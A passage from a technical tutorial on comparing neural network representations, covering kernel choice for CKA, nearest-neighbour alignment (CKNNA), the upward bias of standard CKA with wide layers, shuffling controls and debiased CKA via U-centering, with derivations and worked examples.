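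The test is a limited guide to choosing a kernel. It uses only the order of the scores, so a measure that gave 0.98 to the right layer and 0.97 to all the others would pass, and it can't determine whether the similarity of two layers should be 0.7 or 0.9. It also assumes that layers in the same position should match best, which is reasonable for copies of one architecture but doesn't apply to networks of different designs. The ranking of measures changed with the architecture. CCA with squared correlations did no better than chance in the convolutional networks, but beat linear CKA after three of the four steps in the Transformers. A researcher who picks c by its success on one architecture therefore has little reason to expect the same value to be best on another.

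### Counting only the nearest neighbours

As an RBF kernel narrows, it emphasises close pairs, but it also gives more weight to each example's similarity with itself. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, emphasise close pairs in another way. They hypothesise that networks trained on different data, such as images and text, are converging on a shared representation. They first measured this with CKA and found only a weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for this purpose, since two models needn't agree on exactly how dissimilar an orange is to Bill Gates.

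Their alternative is centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). Let K̄ and L̄ be the linear Gram matrices after subtracting each row's mean. Let αᵢⱼ be 1 if example j is among the k nearest neighbours of example i in both layers, and 0 otherwise. An example does not count as its own neighbour. Then

A(K, L) = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ,

CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) · A(L, L)).

A(K, K) compares a layer with itself, so it includes all k neighbours of every example. The numerator includes only the neighbours that the two layers share. Layers that share few neighbours therefore get a low score, even if the distances to those neighbours match closely between the layers.

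If we replace every product K̄ᵢⱼL̄ᵢⱼ with 1, CKNNA becomes the average fraction of neighbours that the layers share, known as mutual nearest-neighbour alignment. If k includes all the other examples and the activations are centered, CKNNA becomes linear CKA without the self-pairs.

On 1,024 captioned images, Huh and colleagues found no clear relation between how well a language model predicts text and how closely it aligns with vision models when k was large, but the relation became more consistent as k fell. Gröger and colleagues later measured the same relation before and after correcting each score for the level that shuffled data can reach. The correction reduced the correlation between alignment and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.83 to 0.35 for RBF CKA. For CKNNA with k = 10, it stayed at 0.87. In this case, whether the kernel was linear or RBF mattered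 much less than whether the score used all pairs or only near neighbours.

The number of neighbours, k, plays the same role as a bandwidth, and the fraction of the dataset it covers depends on the number of examples, n. Ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 examples but only 0.001% of a million. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the trend Huh and colleagues had reported, measured by mutual nearest neighbours, weakens as the dataset grows. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) reports that CKNNA rises steadily with k, although the ranking of its models stays almost the same. We can therefore compare the size of two CKNNA scores only when they use the same k and n.

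Nearest-neighbour measures also have an advantage when one side of the comparison consists of distances rather than activation vectors. *Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared what robot-control models represent about a scene and an instruction with the recorded movements of the robot's arm. It measured the distance between movements, allowing for differences in speed, and scored the match with a variant of CKNNA with k = 10. Across twelve models, the score correlated at 0.72 with task success (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.91).

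### Choosing a kernel

Recent studies often reach the same conclusion with either kernel. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) relates the similarity of models to their behaviour using four text datasets. Its regression coefficients for linear and RBF CKA differ by at most 0.005, while the confidence intervals are about 0.12 wide. In *MIRCID*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared measurements of gene activity with several representations computed from them. Predicted levels of microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes, had a corrected CKA of 0.28 with the original data under the linear kernel and 0.33 under the RBF kernel. Three standard ways of compressing the data scored between 0.56 and 0.69, so the predicted levels were the least similar to the original data under either kernel.

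The linear kernel is the better default. It has no bandwidth to tune, its score breaks down into principal components, and the computation it needs can grow with n instead of n². An RBF kernel with c well above ρ reproduces the linear score but requires n-by-n matrices.

An RBF kernel is worth using when a few extreme examples dominate the linear score, or when the question is about nonlinear structure, such as the relation y = x² that linear HSIC misses. Being characteristic is not a sufficient reason to choose it, since this property only guarantees what a score of zero means. Values of c between about 0.4 and 1 are a sensible starting point, with the median computed separately for each layer. It is best to report scores for at least two bandwidths alongside the linear score, because a conclusion that holds at only one value of c may come from the bandwidth and not from the networks. At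 c = 0.2 or below, a high score means little unless shuffling the examples of one layer lowers it.

CKNNA suits the narrower question of whether two layers place the same inputs close together. It doesn't measure how the resulting groups are arranged relative to one another, so two layers could both group cats with cats and trucks with trucks but differ in whether dogs are closer to the cats or to the trucks.

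## Why the standard estimate is too high when features outnumber examples

Two unrelated layers have a population CKA of 0, but the standard estimate from a finite sample is higher. If both layers have many more features than there are examples, the estimate can be close to 1. This happens because it includes each example's similarity to itself.

The effect is visible with the three photographs of a cat, a dog and a truck. The inner product of the two Gram matrices was 82, and 46 of that came from the diagonal entries, which compare each photograph with itself. If we assign the second layer's three responses to the photographs in each of the six possible orders, we get scores of 0.93, 0.59 and 0.38, each twice, with an average of 0.63. The score of 0.93 for the correct order is therefore weak evidence that the layers match.

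### Comparing each example with itself

The diagonal entries K_ii and L_ii are the squared lengths of example i's activation vectors in the two layers. They are positive whatever the layers compute, so every product K_ii L_ii adds to the score. If the layers are unrelated, the off-diagonal products K_ij L_ij are negative as often as they are positive, so they tend to cancel.

Only n of the n² entries lie on the diagonal, so its influence fades as n grows. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, separate the two kinds of entry and calculate the average of the standard estimator:

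E[HSIC0] ≈ HSIC + (1/n)(E[k_c(x, x) l_c(y, y)] − HSIC).

The second term is the bias. The larger the diagonal entries are relative to the others, the larger n must be before we can ignore it. With p independent features of similar size, an example's dot product with itself grows in proportion to p, because it is a sum of p squares. The dot product of two different examples is a sum of p terms with random signs, so its typical size grows only as √p.

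### The expected score of two random matrices

Let X and Y be n-by-p and n-by-q matrices of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of K has an average square of p² + 2p, and each of the n(n − 1) other entries has an average square of p. Therefore

E‖K‖² = n(p² + 2p) + n(n − 1)p = np(n + p + 1).

In the inner product of K and L, the diagonal contributes npq on average and the rest contributes nothing. Dividing the averages gives

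CKA ≈ npq / √(np(n + p + 1) · nq(n + q + 1)) = √(pq / ((n + p + 1)(n + q + 1))).

Centering the matrices replaces n + p + 1 with n + p, which makes no practical difference. Smilde and colleagues published this approximation in 2008 for the RV coefficient, an older name for linear CKA. *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* reports that they had found high values in almost every comparison in a study of gene activity, where the measurements on each sample far outnumber the samples.

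For 1,000 examples, the formula gives these scores to unrelated layers:

| | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | q = 10,000 | q = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 100 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| p = 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| p = 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| p = 100,000 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The formula multiplies one factor per layer, so a narrow layer limits the score no matter how wide the other layer is. For two layers of equal width, keeping the score below 0.05 requires at least about 19 times as many examples as features per layer.

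*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 between two unrelated random matrices with 200 examples and 8,192 features each, exactly as the formula predicts. An estimator that leaves out the self-comparisons gave 0.001. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) describes a similar correction of the RV coefficient. With 20 examples and 100 features, the corrected values were around 0, while the formula predicts 0.83 without the correction.

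The high score correctly describes the two samples, but it is too high as an estimate of what unlimited examples would give. With 200 examples and 8,192 independent features, all pairs of examples are nearly the same distance apart. In both layers, the examples therefore form an almost regular simplex, the many-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle. We can rotate one regular simplex onto another whichever example sits at which corner, so the two samples have nearly the same shape.

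### Why effective dimensionality matters more than width

The neurons of a trained network are correlated, so the formula for independent features usually overstates the bias. We can derive a better formula by writing CKA as a weighted sum of the squared correlations ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩² between the principal components of the two layers.

There are n − 1 perpendicular patterns across n centered examples, and the squared correlations of aᵢ with a full set of them add up to 1. If the components of one layer point in random directions relative to those of the other, each squared correlation is therefore 1/(n − 1) on average. The numerator of CKA becomes (Σλᵢ)(Σηⱼ)/(n − 1), and dividing by √(Σλᵢ²) √(Σηⱼ²) gives

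average chance score = √(D_X D_Y) / (n − 1),

where D_X and D_Y are the effective dimensionalities of the two layers in the sample. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, proves that this is exact for random orientations. It is also the exact average over all ways of shuffling the examples of one layer. The photographs have D_X = 1.6 and D_Y = 1, which gives √1.6/2 = 0.63, the average we found by listing the six orders. The result holds for any kernel because it uses only the eigenvalues of the centered Gram matrices.

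The number of neurons doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose two unrelated layers each have 4,096 neurons but an effective dimensionality of 20. With 1,000 examples, their average chance score is 0.02. If the neurons within each layer were independent, it would be 0.80.

Bavaud also calculates how much the chance score varies. For two random 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is about 0.0007. Someone who repeated the comparison with new random matrices would get almost the same score each time and could easily mistake that consistency for reliability.

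The effective dimensionality of a sample can't exceed n − 1, so a small sample can greatly understate the population value. Chun and colleagues derive the expected score from population quantities instead, and their result also covers layers that are related. It simplifies if both layers have the same population dimensionality D, all examples are equally far from the mean and we record every neuron. Writing C for the population CKA, we get

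expected score ≈ ((n − 1)C + D) / (n − 1 + D).

This is a weighted average of C and 1, with weights n − 1 and D. The bias therefore pulls the score towards 1 and raises it most when the true similarity is low. If examples differ in their distance from the mean, the general formula has extra terms. For random normal features, those terms account for the small difference between this formula and the earlier one.

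Language models provide a test. REEF, a method for checking whether one model derives from another, computes CKA from only 200 texts. Tang and colleagues applied it to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven models, and compared standard CKA with the corrected version:

| Pairs of models | Standard CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Different families | 0.718 | 0.646 |
| Base and instruction-tuned versions of one model | 0.843 | 0.801 |

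If these models used all their dimensions equally, a typical width of 4,096 would give even unrelated models a score of 0.95. The actual bias is far smaller, and the weighted average matches it for pairs from different families when the effective dimensionality D is about 50. With the same D, the weighted average predicts a standard score of 0.84 for the related pairs, almost exactly what Tang and colleagues measured.

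Most of the similarity between the unrelated models is therefore not due to this bias. In a separate comparison across layers, corrected CKA averaged 0.69 for the seven base models and 0.46 for copies with random weights. Training accounts for part of the similarity, and the shared inputs and architecture may account for much of the rest.

### Brain recordings and image networks

Neuroscientists often have thousands of measurements for each image but only a few hundred images. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) studies how the bias affects comparisons based on such data.

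The first test compared two matrices of random numbers, each with 1,024 rows. The first had 1,024 columns, and the second had between 10 and 250,000. Standard CKA rose steeply as columns were added, while the corrected score stayed near 0. The formula for standard CKA gives 0.07 for 10 columns, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000. The first matrix limits the score to about 0.71 however many columns the second has, so this test can't produce the "maximum value" that the abstract says standard CKA can reach on random data. A score near 1 would require both matrices to have far more columns than rows.

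Murphy and colleagues then analyzed two datasets of brain recordings from people looking at photographs of objects. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain called voxels, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures magnetic fields outside the head. They used three participants from each dataset, with 720 images for fMRI and 1,854 for MEG. They began the fMRI analysis with the primary visual cortex, V1. For MEG, they used 39 sensors at the back of the head and averaged their signals from 100 to 150 milliseconds after each image appeared.

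They compared these recordings with the layers of two image classifiers: ResNet18, a standard residual network, and CORnet-S, whose stages imitate those of the visual system. Each comparison used the recordings in their true order, the same recordings with the images shuffled, and random numbers in a matrix of the same size. The results were similar for both networks:

| Data compared with the network | Standard CKA | Corrected CKA |
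|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | High | About 0 |
| fMRI, shuffled | Rises across the layers | About 0 |
| fMRI, true order | Slightly above shuffled | Small but positive |
| MEG, shuffled | Rises across the layers | About 0 |
| MEG, true order | Same as shuffled | About 0 |

Without the shuffled recordings, a researcher could easily conclude from standard CKA that both networks process images as the brain does and that the match improves with depth. Murphy and colleagues detected no match for MEG, although they think cleaner data might reveal one.

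They also compared ResNet18 with nine regions of the visual system. Standard CKA was again only slightly higher for the true image order than for the shuffled one. The corrected scores recovered a pattern found in earlier research, where early visual regions match the lower layers of a network and later regions match the upper layers. In another test, they shuffled a growing share of the images. The score for V1 fell gradually, but the score for the left parahippocampal place area, which had shown no corrected similarity, didn't change.

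Murphy and colleagues report that shuffled brain recordings and random numbers get different standard CKA scores, even when the random numbers have the same mean and standard deviation as each voxel or sensor. They suggest that standard CKA responds partly to a general pattern of brain activity that is present whichever image a person sees. Effective dimensionality provides a simpler explanation that doesn't require such a pattern. Neighbouring voxels tend to be correlated, so real recordings vary in fewer directions than independent random numbers do, even when the means and standard deviations match. Bavaud's formula therefore gives different chance scores for the two kinds of data when the network layer is held fixed.

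### Choosing a control

Random numbers show how large the bias can become for matrices of a given size. Shuffling shows how large it is for the actual data, because it leaves the eigenvalues of both Gram matrices unchanged and removes only the correspondence between examples. The chance score is often much higher for random numbers than for the data, so a researcher who compares only with random numbers could dismiss a real match.

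Gröger and colleagues used shuffling to correct any similarity measure. They set a threshold τ at the 95% level with 200 shuffles, as in the shuffling test of independence. A score s above the threshold becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes 0. A perfect score stays at 1. If the threshold is 0.50, a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0.10. On unrelated random data, the corrected score was above 0 in no more than 5% of cases, as intended. For CKA, the corrected scores closely matched those obtained by removing the bias by formula.

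Shuffling is valid only if the examples are interchangeable. Tokens from the same text, or frames from the same video, tend to resemble one another, and shuffling them individually breaks up these groups as well as the correspondence between the layers. Gröger and colleagues recommend using only shuffles that preserve the groups.

Shuffling can also check a corrected estimator. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compared layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons on 25,000 examples and found a corrected CKA of at most 0.00054 after shuffling. The bias would have been modest even without a correction, since the formula for random matrices gives 0.08 for two layers of 2,048 independent neurons, and correlated neurons would give less.

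Added noise can raise standard CKA too. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) studied how best to summarise a language model's activations while it writes. They asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions, averaged its activations over the tokens it generated, and measured how well these averages matched the vision model DINOv2's representations of the images.

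To test whether averaging helps only by reducing noise, they added random noise to the averages 100 times, using both correct and shuffled caption-image pairs. They report that noise and shuffling increased standard CKA, although neither creates a real correspondence. The corrected score was lower for the noisy versions than for the original averages when the pairs were correct, but there was no such difference when the pairs were shuffled.

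Noise in every direction raises the effective dimensionality, and with it the chance score. Shuffling alone doesn't change the effective dimensionality, so noise is the likelier cause of the increase in both conditions. Standard CKA would have been a poor choice for this study. Averaging over tokens removes noise, so it would have lowered the bias while improving the match, which could have hidden some of the benefit. With the corrected score, Wang and colleagues found that averaging over the generated tokens gave a better match than any single token.

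### False trends across layers of different width

A constant bias would matter little to a study that only ranks layers. But the layers of a network often differ in width and effective dimensionality, so the bias differs too. Suppose we compare a fixed layer, with an effective dimensionality of 200, with four layers of another network on 1,000 examples. The population CKA is 0.20 in every case. Under the same assumptions as before, but with different dimensionalities for the two layers, the result of Chun and colleagues gives these expected scores:

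| Effective dimensionality of the other layer | Population CKA | Expected standard CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 2,500 | 0.20 | 0.44 |

If the four layers come in this order, similarity seems to nearly double with depth, and in the reverse order it seems to fall by almost half. In the brain data, the scores for shuffled recordings rose in the same way. Shuffling had removed any correspondence with the images, and the recordings were the same for every layer, so the increase must reflect the growing effective dimensionality of the network's layers.

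The same problem affects comparisons between brain regions. V1 had 997 voxels on average across the three participants, while the left fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, had 112. With 720 images, a matrix of random numbers the size of V1 would score about twice as high against any given network layer as one the size of the face area. For MEG, each time point has 39 features, so using ten time points instead of one raises the total to 390 and roughly triples the chance score for random numbers. A researcher could therefore mistake the effect of a longer recording window for a better match. The corrected score removes these chance differences, although Chun and colleagues point out that it can still depend on the number of neurons recorded when the layers are related.

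Trends across whole models can arise in the same way. In Gröger and colleagues' comparison of language and vision models, the ratio of features to examples ranged from 0.19 to 8. More capable language models also tend to be wider, so their chance scores can be higher. This helps explain why the relation between linear CKA and language ability weakened so much after the shuffled-data correction. Nearest-neighbour measures are much less affected. With 10 nearest neighbours chosen from 1,024 examples, two unrelated models share about 1% of their neighbours on average, whatever their widths.

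The relation may also have weakened because that study reported only the highest score among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, and the maximum of many chance scores tends to be higher than the maximum of a few. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying each shuffle to all of a model's layers at once and taking the maximum again.

For CKA on about 1,000 examples, however, this effect should be much smaller than the effect of width. Bavaud's variance formula implies that the chance score of a given pair of layers has a standard deviation of at most about 0.0014, while differences in width can change the average chance score by several tenths. Reporting the maximum is therefore misleading mainly because it favours the pair of layers with the highest effective dimensionality, even if another pair matches better.

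## The unbiased criterion and debiased alignment

Shuffling measures how much of a CKA score comes from comparing each example with itself. Debiased CKA leaves those comparisons out by replacing the standard estimator, HSIC0, with an unbiased one, HSIC1, in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA.

HSIC1 comes from research on feature selection. In *Feature Selection via Dependence Maximization* (2012), Song, Smola and colleagues used HSIC to find the features of a dataset that depend most strongly on its labels. They had first published HSIC1 in 2007. According to Murphy and colleagues, Kornblith and colleagues added it to CKA in an updated version of their paper.

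### Averages over distinct examples

The population value of HSIC combines three averages:

HSIC = E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] − 2E[a(x) b(y)] + E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)].

The first average involves two independent examples. The second involves three, because a(x) compares x with one other example and b(y) compares y with another. The third is a product of two averages, each over its own pair, so it involves four. HSIC0 estimates all three from every combination of examples in the sample, including those that repeat an example, whereas HSIC1 uses only combinations of distinct examples.

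Let K̃ and L̃ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let rᵢ and sᵢ be the sums of their rows. We need three totals:

S₁ = Σᵢ Σⱼ K̃ᵢⱼL̃ᵢⱼ,  S₂ = Σᵢ rᵢsᵢ,  S₃ = (Σᵢ rᵢ)(Σᵢ sᵢ).

S₁ already contains only pairs of different examples. S₂ sums the products KᵢⱼLᵢₘ, including those where j = m. Those products add up to S₁, so we subtract S₁ from S₂.

S₃ multiplies every pair in the first layer by every pair in the second. The two pairs can share one example in four ways, and each way contributes S₂ − S₁. They can share both examples in two ways, and each contributes S₁. Subtracting all of these leaves S₃ − 4S₂ + 2S₁. Dividing each sum by its number of terms gives the three unbiased estimates:

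| Population average | Sum over distinct examples | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| E[k(x, x′) l(y, y′)] | S₁ | n(n − 1) |
| E[a(x) b(y)] | S₂ − S₁ | n(n − 1)(n − 2) |
| E[k(x, x′)] E[l(y, y′)] | S₃ − 4S₂ + 2S₁ | n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) |

We now add the first estimate, minus twice the second, plus the third. S₁ appears in all three, and its total coefficient is

[1/(n(n − 1))] × [1 + 2/(n − 2) + 2/((n − 2)(n − 3))].

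The second bracket simplifies to (n − 1)/(n − 3), so the coefficient is 1/(n(n − 3)). The coefficients of S₂ and S₃ simplify in the same way, and the result is

HSIC1 = [S₁ − 2S₂/(n − 2) + S₃/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3)).

HSIC1 is a U-statistic, an average of one function over groups of distinct examples. For four different examples i, j, q and r, the function is

h = Kᵢⱼ(Lᵢⱼ + L_qr − 2L_iq).

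Averaging h over every ordered choice of four examples gives the three estimates in the table with the right signs. Statisticians call this average a U-statistic of order four because each group contains four examples. If the examples are independent draws, the expected value of h for every group is the population HSIC, so the expected value of the average is too. A sample of 1,000 examples contains about 41 billion groups of four, but the closed formula needs only sums over the million entries of each Gram matrix.

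### U-centering

The formula for HSIC1 subtracts numbers of similar size, and it isn't clear from the formula whether a layer's estimated HSIC with itself can be negative. If it can, the square root in CKA might not exist. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, give an equivalent form that resolves this question. They wanted an unbiased estimate of distance covariance that was also an inner product between matrices. Ordinary centering didn't provide one, so they introduced U-centering.

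For a Gram matrix, U-centering starts from K̃ and replaces each off-diagonal entry with

(K_u)ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − rᵢ/(n − 2) − rⱼ/(n − 2) + R/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where R is the sum of all the rᵢ. The diagonal stays at zero. Ordinary centering makes every row sum to zero with the diagonal included. U-centering makes every row sum to zero without it, which is why the divisors are n − 2 and n − 1 instead of n. Defining L_u in the same way, we get

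HSIC1 = Σᵢ Σⱼ (K_u)ᵢⱼ(L_u)ᵢⱼ / (n(n − 3)).

We can check this by writing out the entries of L_u. Each off-diagonal entry is Lᵢⱼ plus a term that depends only on i, a term that depends only on j, and a constant. The rows and columns of K_u sum to zero, so the added terms contribute nothing to the inner product, and we can replace L_u with L̃. Expanding K_u then gives S₁ − 2S₂/(n − 2) + S₃/((n − 1)(n − 2)), as required. *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* (2014) proves that the same inner product, applied to distances, is a U-statistic.

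The self-term HSIC1(K, K) is now a sum of squares divided by n(n − 3), so it can't be negative. Debiased CKA is

⟨K_u, L_u⟩ / (‖K_u‖ ‖L_u‖),

which is again the cosine of an angle, so it lies between −1 and 1. Unlike the standard score, it can be negative, because a matrix with a zero diagonal can't be written as a matrix times its own transpose unless it is zero everywhere.

U-centering needs at least four examples. The U-centered matrix has one entry for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of examples, and each of its n rows must sum to zero, which leaves n(n − 3)/2 entries free to vary. With three examples none are free, so K_u is always zero and the photographs of the cat, the dog and the truck have no debiased score. With more examples, the score is still undefined if K_u is zero. Székely and Rizzo show that a U-centered distance matrix is zero if all the points are equally far apart, or if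 all but one of them coincide, and the same is true for a linear kernel.

U-centering removes any term of the form fᵢ + fⱼ from the off-diagonal entries. Shifting all the activations by a constant vector only adds terms of this form to a linear Gram matrix, so we don't have to center the data before computing debiased CKA. The squared distance Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ also differs from −2Kᵢⱼ only by a term of this form, so the equivalence between CKA and representational similarity analysis still holds after the correction, provided we U-center both distance matrices.

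If the Gram matrices are already centered, the formula becomes simpler. Each row of K_c sums to zero, so without its diagonal entry it sums to −(K_c)ᵢᵢ. Substituting this into the three totals gives

n(n − 3) HSIC1 = tr(K_cL_c) − [n/(n − 2)] Σᵢ (K_c)ᵢᵢ(L_c)ᵢᵢ + tr(K_c) tr(L_c)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

The first term is the numerator of the standard score, and the other two are the correction. With linear kernels, the first term equals ‖YᵀX‖² and the diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the centered activation vectors. As with the standard score, we can therefore compute debiased linear CKA without forming any n-by-n matrix.

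The correction also reduces the influence of a single extreme example, whose largest entry in a linear Gram matrix is its product with itself. But it hardly reduces the influence of a group of extreme examples that lie in the same direction, because their products with one another remain in the matrix.

### Four examples in full

Suppose one layer has a single neuron with responses x = (−1, −1, 1, 1) to four inputs. Another layer has a single neuron whose responses y are a random reordering of x, so the two layers are unrelated. There are six equally likely patterns for y, and two of them, x and −x, group the inputs the same way x does. For single neurons, standard linear CKA is the squared correlation, which is 1 for these two patterns and 0 for the other four, so its average is 1/3.

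The debiased score uses the product of the responses to each pair of different inputs. One of the four patterns that group the inputs differently is y = (−1, 1, −1, 1). Without the diagonal entries, each row of the Gram matrix of x sums to −1, and the whole matrix sums to −4. U-centering therefore adds ½ + ½ − 4/6 = 1/3 to every off-diagonal entry. The same is true for y.

| Pairs of inputs | K | K_u | L | L_u |
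|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 1 | 4/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| 1 and 3, 2 and 4 | −1 | −2/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 1 and 4, 2 and 3 | −1 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |

Each row of the table stands for four entries of each matrix, because it covers two pairs and every pair appears on both sides of the diagonal. The inner product of K_u and L_u is 4 × (−8/9 − 8/9 + 4/9) = −16/3. The squared norm of each matrix is 4 × (16/9 + 4/9 + 4/9) = 32/3. Debiased CKA is therefore −½. The other three patterns of this kind give the same value, and the two matching patterns give 1.

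| Reordering | Probability | Standard CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups the inputs as x does | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Groups them differently | 2/3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 1/3 | 0 |

The value −½ has a geometric explanation. With four examples, K_u has only two free entries, so we can draw it as an arrow in a plane. The three ways to split the examples into two pairs give arrows 120 degrees apart, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −½.

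As in this example, debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over all reorderings of one layer's examples for any dataset for which it is defined. Reordering changes neither self-term, so the denominator stays fixed. Over all reorderings, each off-diagonal entry of K_u is paired equally often with every off-diagonal entry of L_u, and those entries of L_u average zero. The expected score is therefore 0, the correct value, when the two layers are independent.

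With four examples and one neuron per layer, the correction raises the standard deviation of the score from 0.47 to 0.71. The mean squared error rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so the standard score is more accurate by that measure. The correction is worthwhile when the bias is large compared with the standard deviation, as it is for wide layers.

### Dropping the diagonal alone

A simpler correction is to set the diagonals of the two centered linear Gram matrices to zero and take the cosine between the resulting matrices. Smilde, Kiers and colleagues introduced this as the modified RV coefficient, or RV2, in *Matrix correlations for high-dimensional data* (2009), for studies of genes and metabolites. It also ranges from −1 to 1. Murphy and colleagues found that RV2, like debiased CKA, stayed near 0 in their random-number test, but they did not pursue it further because it applies only to the linear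 case.

RV2 removes most but not all of the bias. In the four-example case it gives 1 when the groupings match and −1/3 when they differ, so its average is 1/9. The remaining bias comes from centering. Each row of a centered Gram matrix sums to zero and has a positive diagonal entry, so its other entries are slightly negative on average. This happens in both layers, and the product of two negative averages is positive, which biases RV2 upward.

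The remainder is usually tiny, but it becomes large when the number of features approaches the square of the number of examples. For two unrelated layers with p independent features each, the off-diagonal entries have mean about −p/n and variance about p, so the average RV2 is roughly p/(n² + p). With 100 examples, this is 0.09 for 1,000 features and 0.50 for 10,000. A test on random numbers won't reveal the problem if it skips the centering step. U-centering avoids the problem because, as Székely and Rizzo prove, adding a constant to all the off-diagonal entries leaves the U-centered matrix unchanged.

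*Another look at matrix correlations* (2019) proposes another repair, which splits each matrix into three parts that don't depend on its trace and uses them to measure different aspects of the correlation between two datasets. For comparing neural networks, debiased CKA is a better choice than RV2 because it works with any kernel and requires hardly any extra computation.

### Why the ratio is still biased

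HSIC1 is unbiased, but debiased CKA can still be biased because it divides one HSIC1 value by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. Suppose the numerator is always 1 and the correct denominator is 1, but a sample gives a denominator of either 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The denominator is right on average, but the ratio is either 2 or 0.67, which averages to 1.33 instead of 1.

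Chun and colleagues work out the size of the effect. Let u be the relative error of HSIC1(K, L), so that the estimate equals the population value times 1 + u. Let v and w be the relative errors of the two self-terms. Then

debiased CKA = CKA × (1 + u) / √((1 + v)(1 + w)).

For small errors, 1/√(1 + v) is approximately 1 − v/2 + 3v²/8. Multiplying out and keeping terms up to the second order gives

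1 + u − v/2 − w/2 + 3v²/8 + 3w²/8 + vw/4 − uv/2 − uw/2.

Because each HSIC1 is unbiased, u, v and w average zero and the first-order terms disappear. The squares and products don't, so

bias ≈ CKA × [⅜Var(v) + ⅜Var(w) + ¼Cov(v, w) − ½Cov(u, v) − ½Cov(u, w)].

The variances raise the score, while the covariances with u usually lower it, because a sample with unusually large self-terms tends to have a large cross-term too. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the data. When a layer is compared with itself, all three errors are equal, so the terms cancel and the score is always 1.

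These variances and covariances shrink in proportion to 1/n. If each relative error has a standard deviation of 10% and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the bias is about 0.4% of the score, so a population value of 0.500 would become about 0.502. In a simulation with a known CKA, Chun and colleagues compared debiased scores from single samples with scores from HSIC1 values averaged over 500 samples before the division, which removes nearly all of this bias. The two sets of scores almost coincided. The bias of the ratio is therefore a minor concern in most studies, although Xiong and colleagues proved that no formula eliminates it for every source of data.

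### Scores below zero

The population value of CKA is never negative, so a negative debiased score always comes from estimation error. It doesn't mean that two layers have opposite representations. If y = −x, the neurons respond in opposite ways, but the score is 1 because the distances between inputs are the same.

The error can be extreme in small samples. Suppose the first layer is again x = (−1, −1, 1, 1), and a second layer of two neurons places the same inputs at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Inputs that coincide in the first layer are then at opposite ends of an axis in the second. Debiased CKA is −1, but if these four inputs were the whole population, the population CKA would be 0, which is also the standard score.

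Averages should include negative scores. In the table for the four examples, replacing −0.5 with 0 would raise the average from 0 back to 1/3, which is the bias we set out to remove.

Across all reorderings of the n examples in one layer, the chance scores of debiased CKA have a standard deviation of exactly √(2/(n(n − 3))), whatever the kernel or the width of the layers. This gives the 0.71 found for four examples, about 0.007 for 200 and about 0.0014 for 1,000. A score of −0.005 from 200 examples is therefore within the range expected by chance.

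A score far below that range suggests that the examples were not independent draws. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 images by combining each of 20 colours with each of 50 shapes. One layer responds only to colour and treats all colours as equally different, and another does the same with shape. The standard score is exactly 0 because every colour appears equally often with every shape. Debiased CKA is −0.03, about 22 standard deviations below zero. In a random sample, some colours would happen to appear more often with some shapes, and HSIC1 subtracts the similarity that such coincidences would create. This design has no such coincidences, so the subtraction makes the score negative. If a researcher cares only about a fixed set of inputs and has tested them all, the standard score is the exact value and needs no correction.

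Dependence between examples can also make the debiased score too high. Suppose each of the four examples is a text of 100 tokens, all with the same activations within a text, and we treat every token as an example. Leaving out self-pairs removes only one in 100 of the comparisons within each text. If we reorder whole texts at random, the average debiased score is 0.33, almost the same as the uncorrected average. In real texts, activations differ between tokens, but the more similar they are, the more of the bias remains. Using one token per text, or averaging the activations over each text, avoids the problem.

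### Testing a single score

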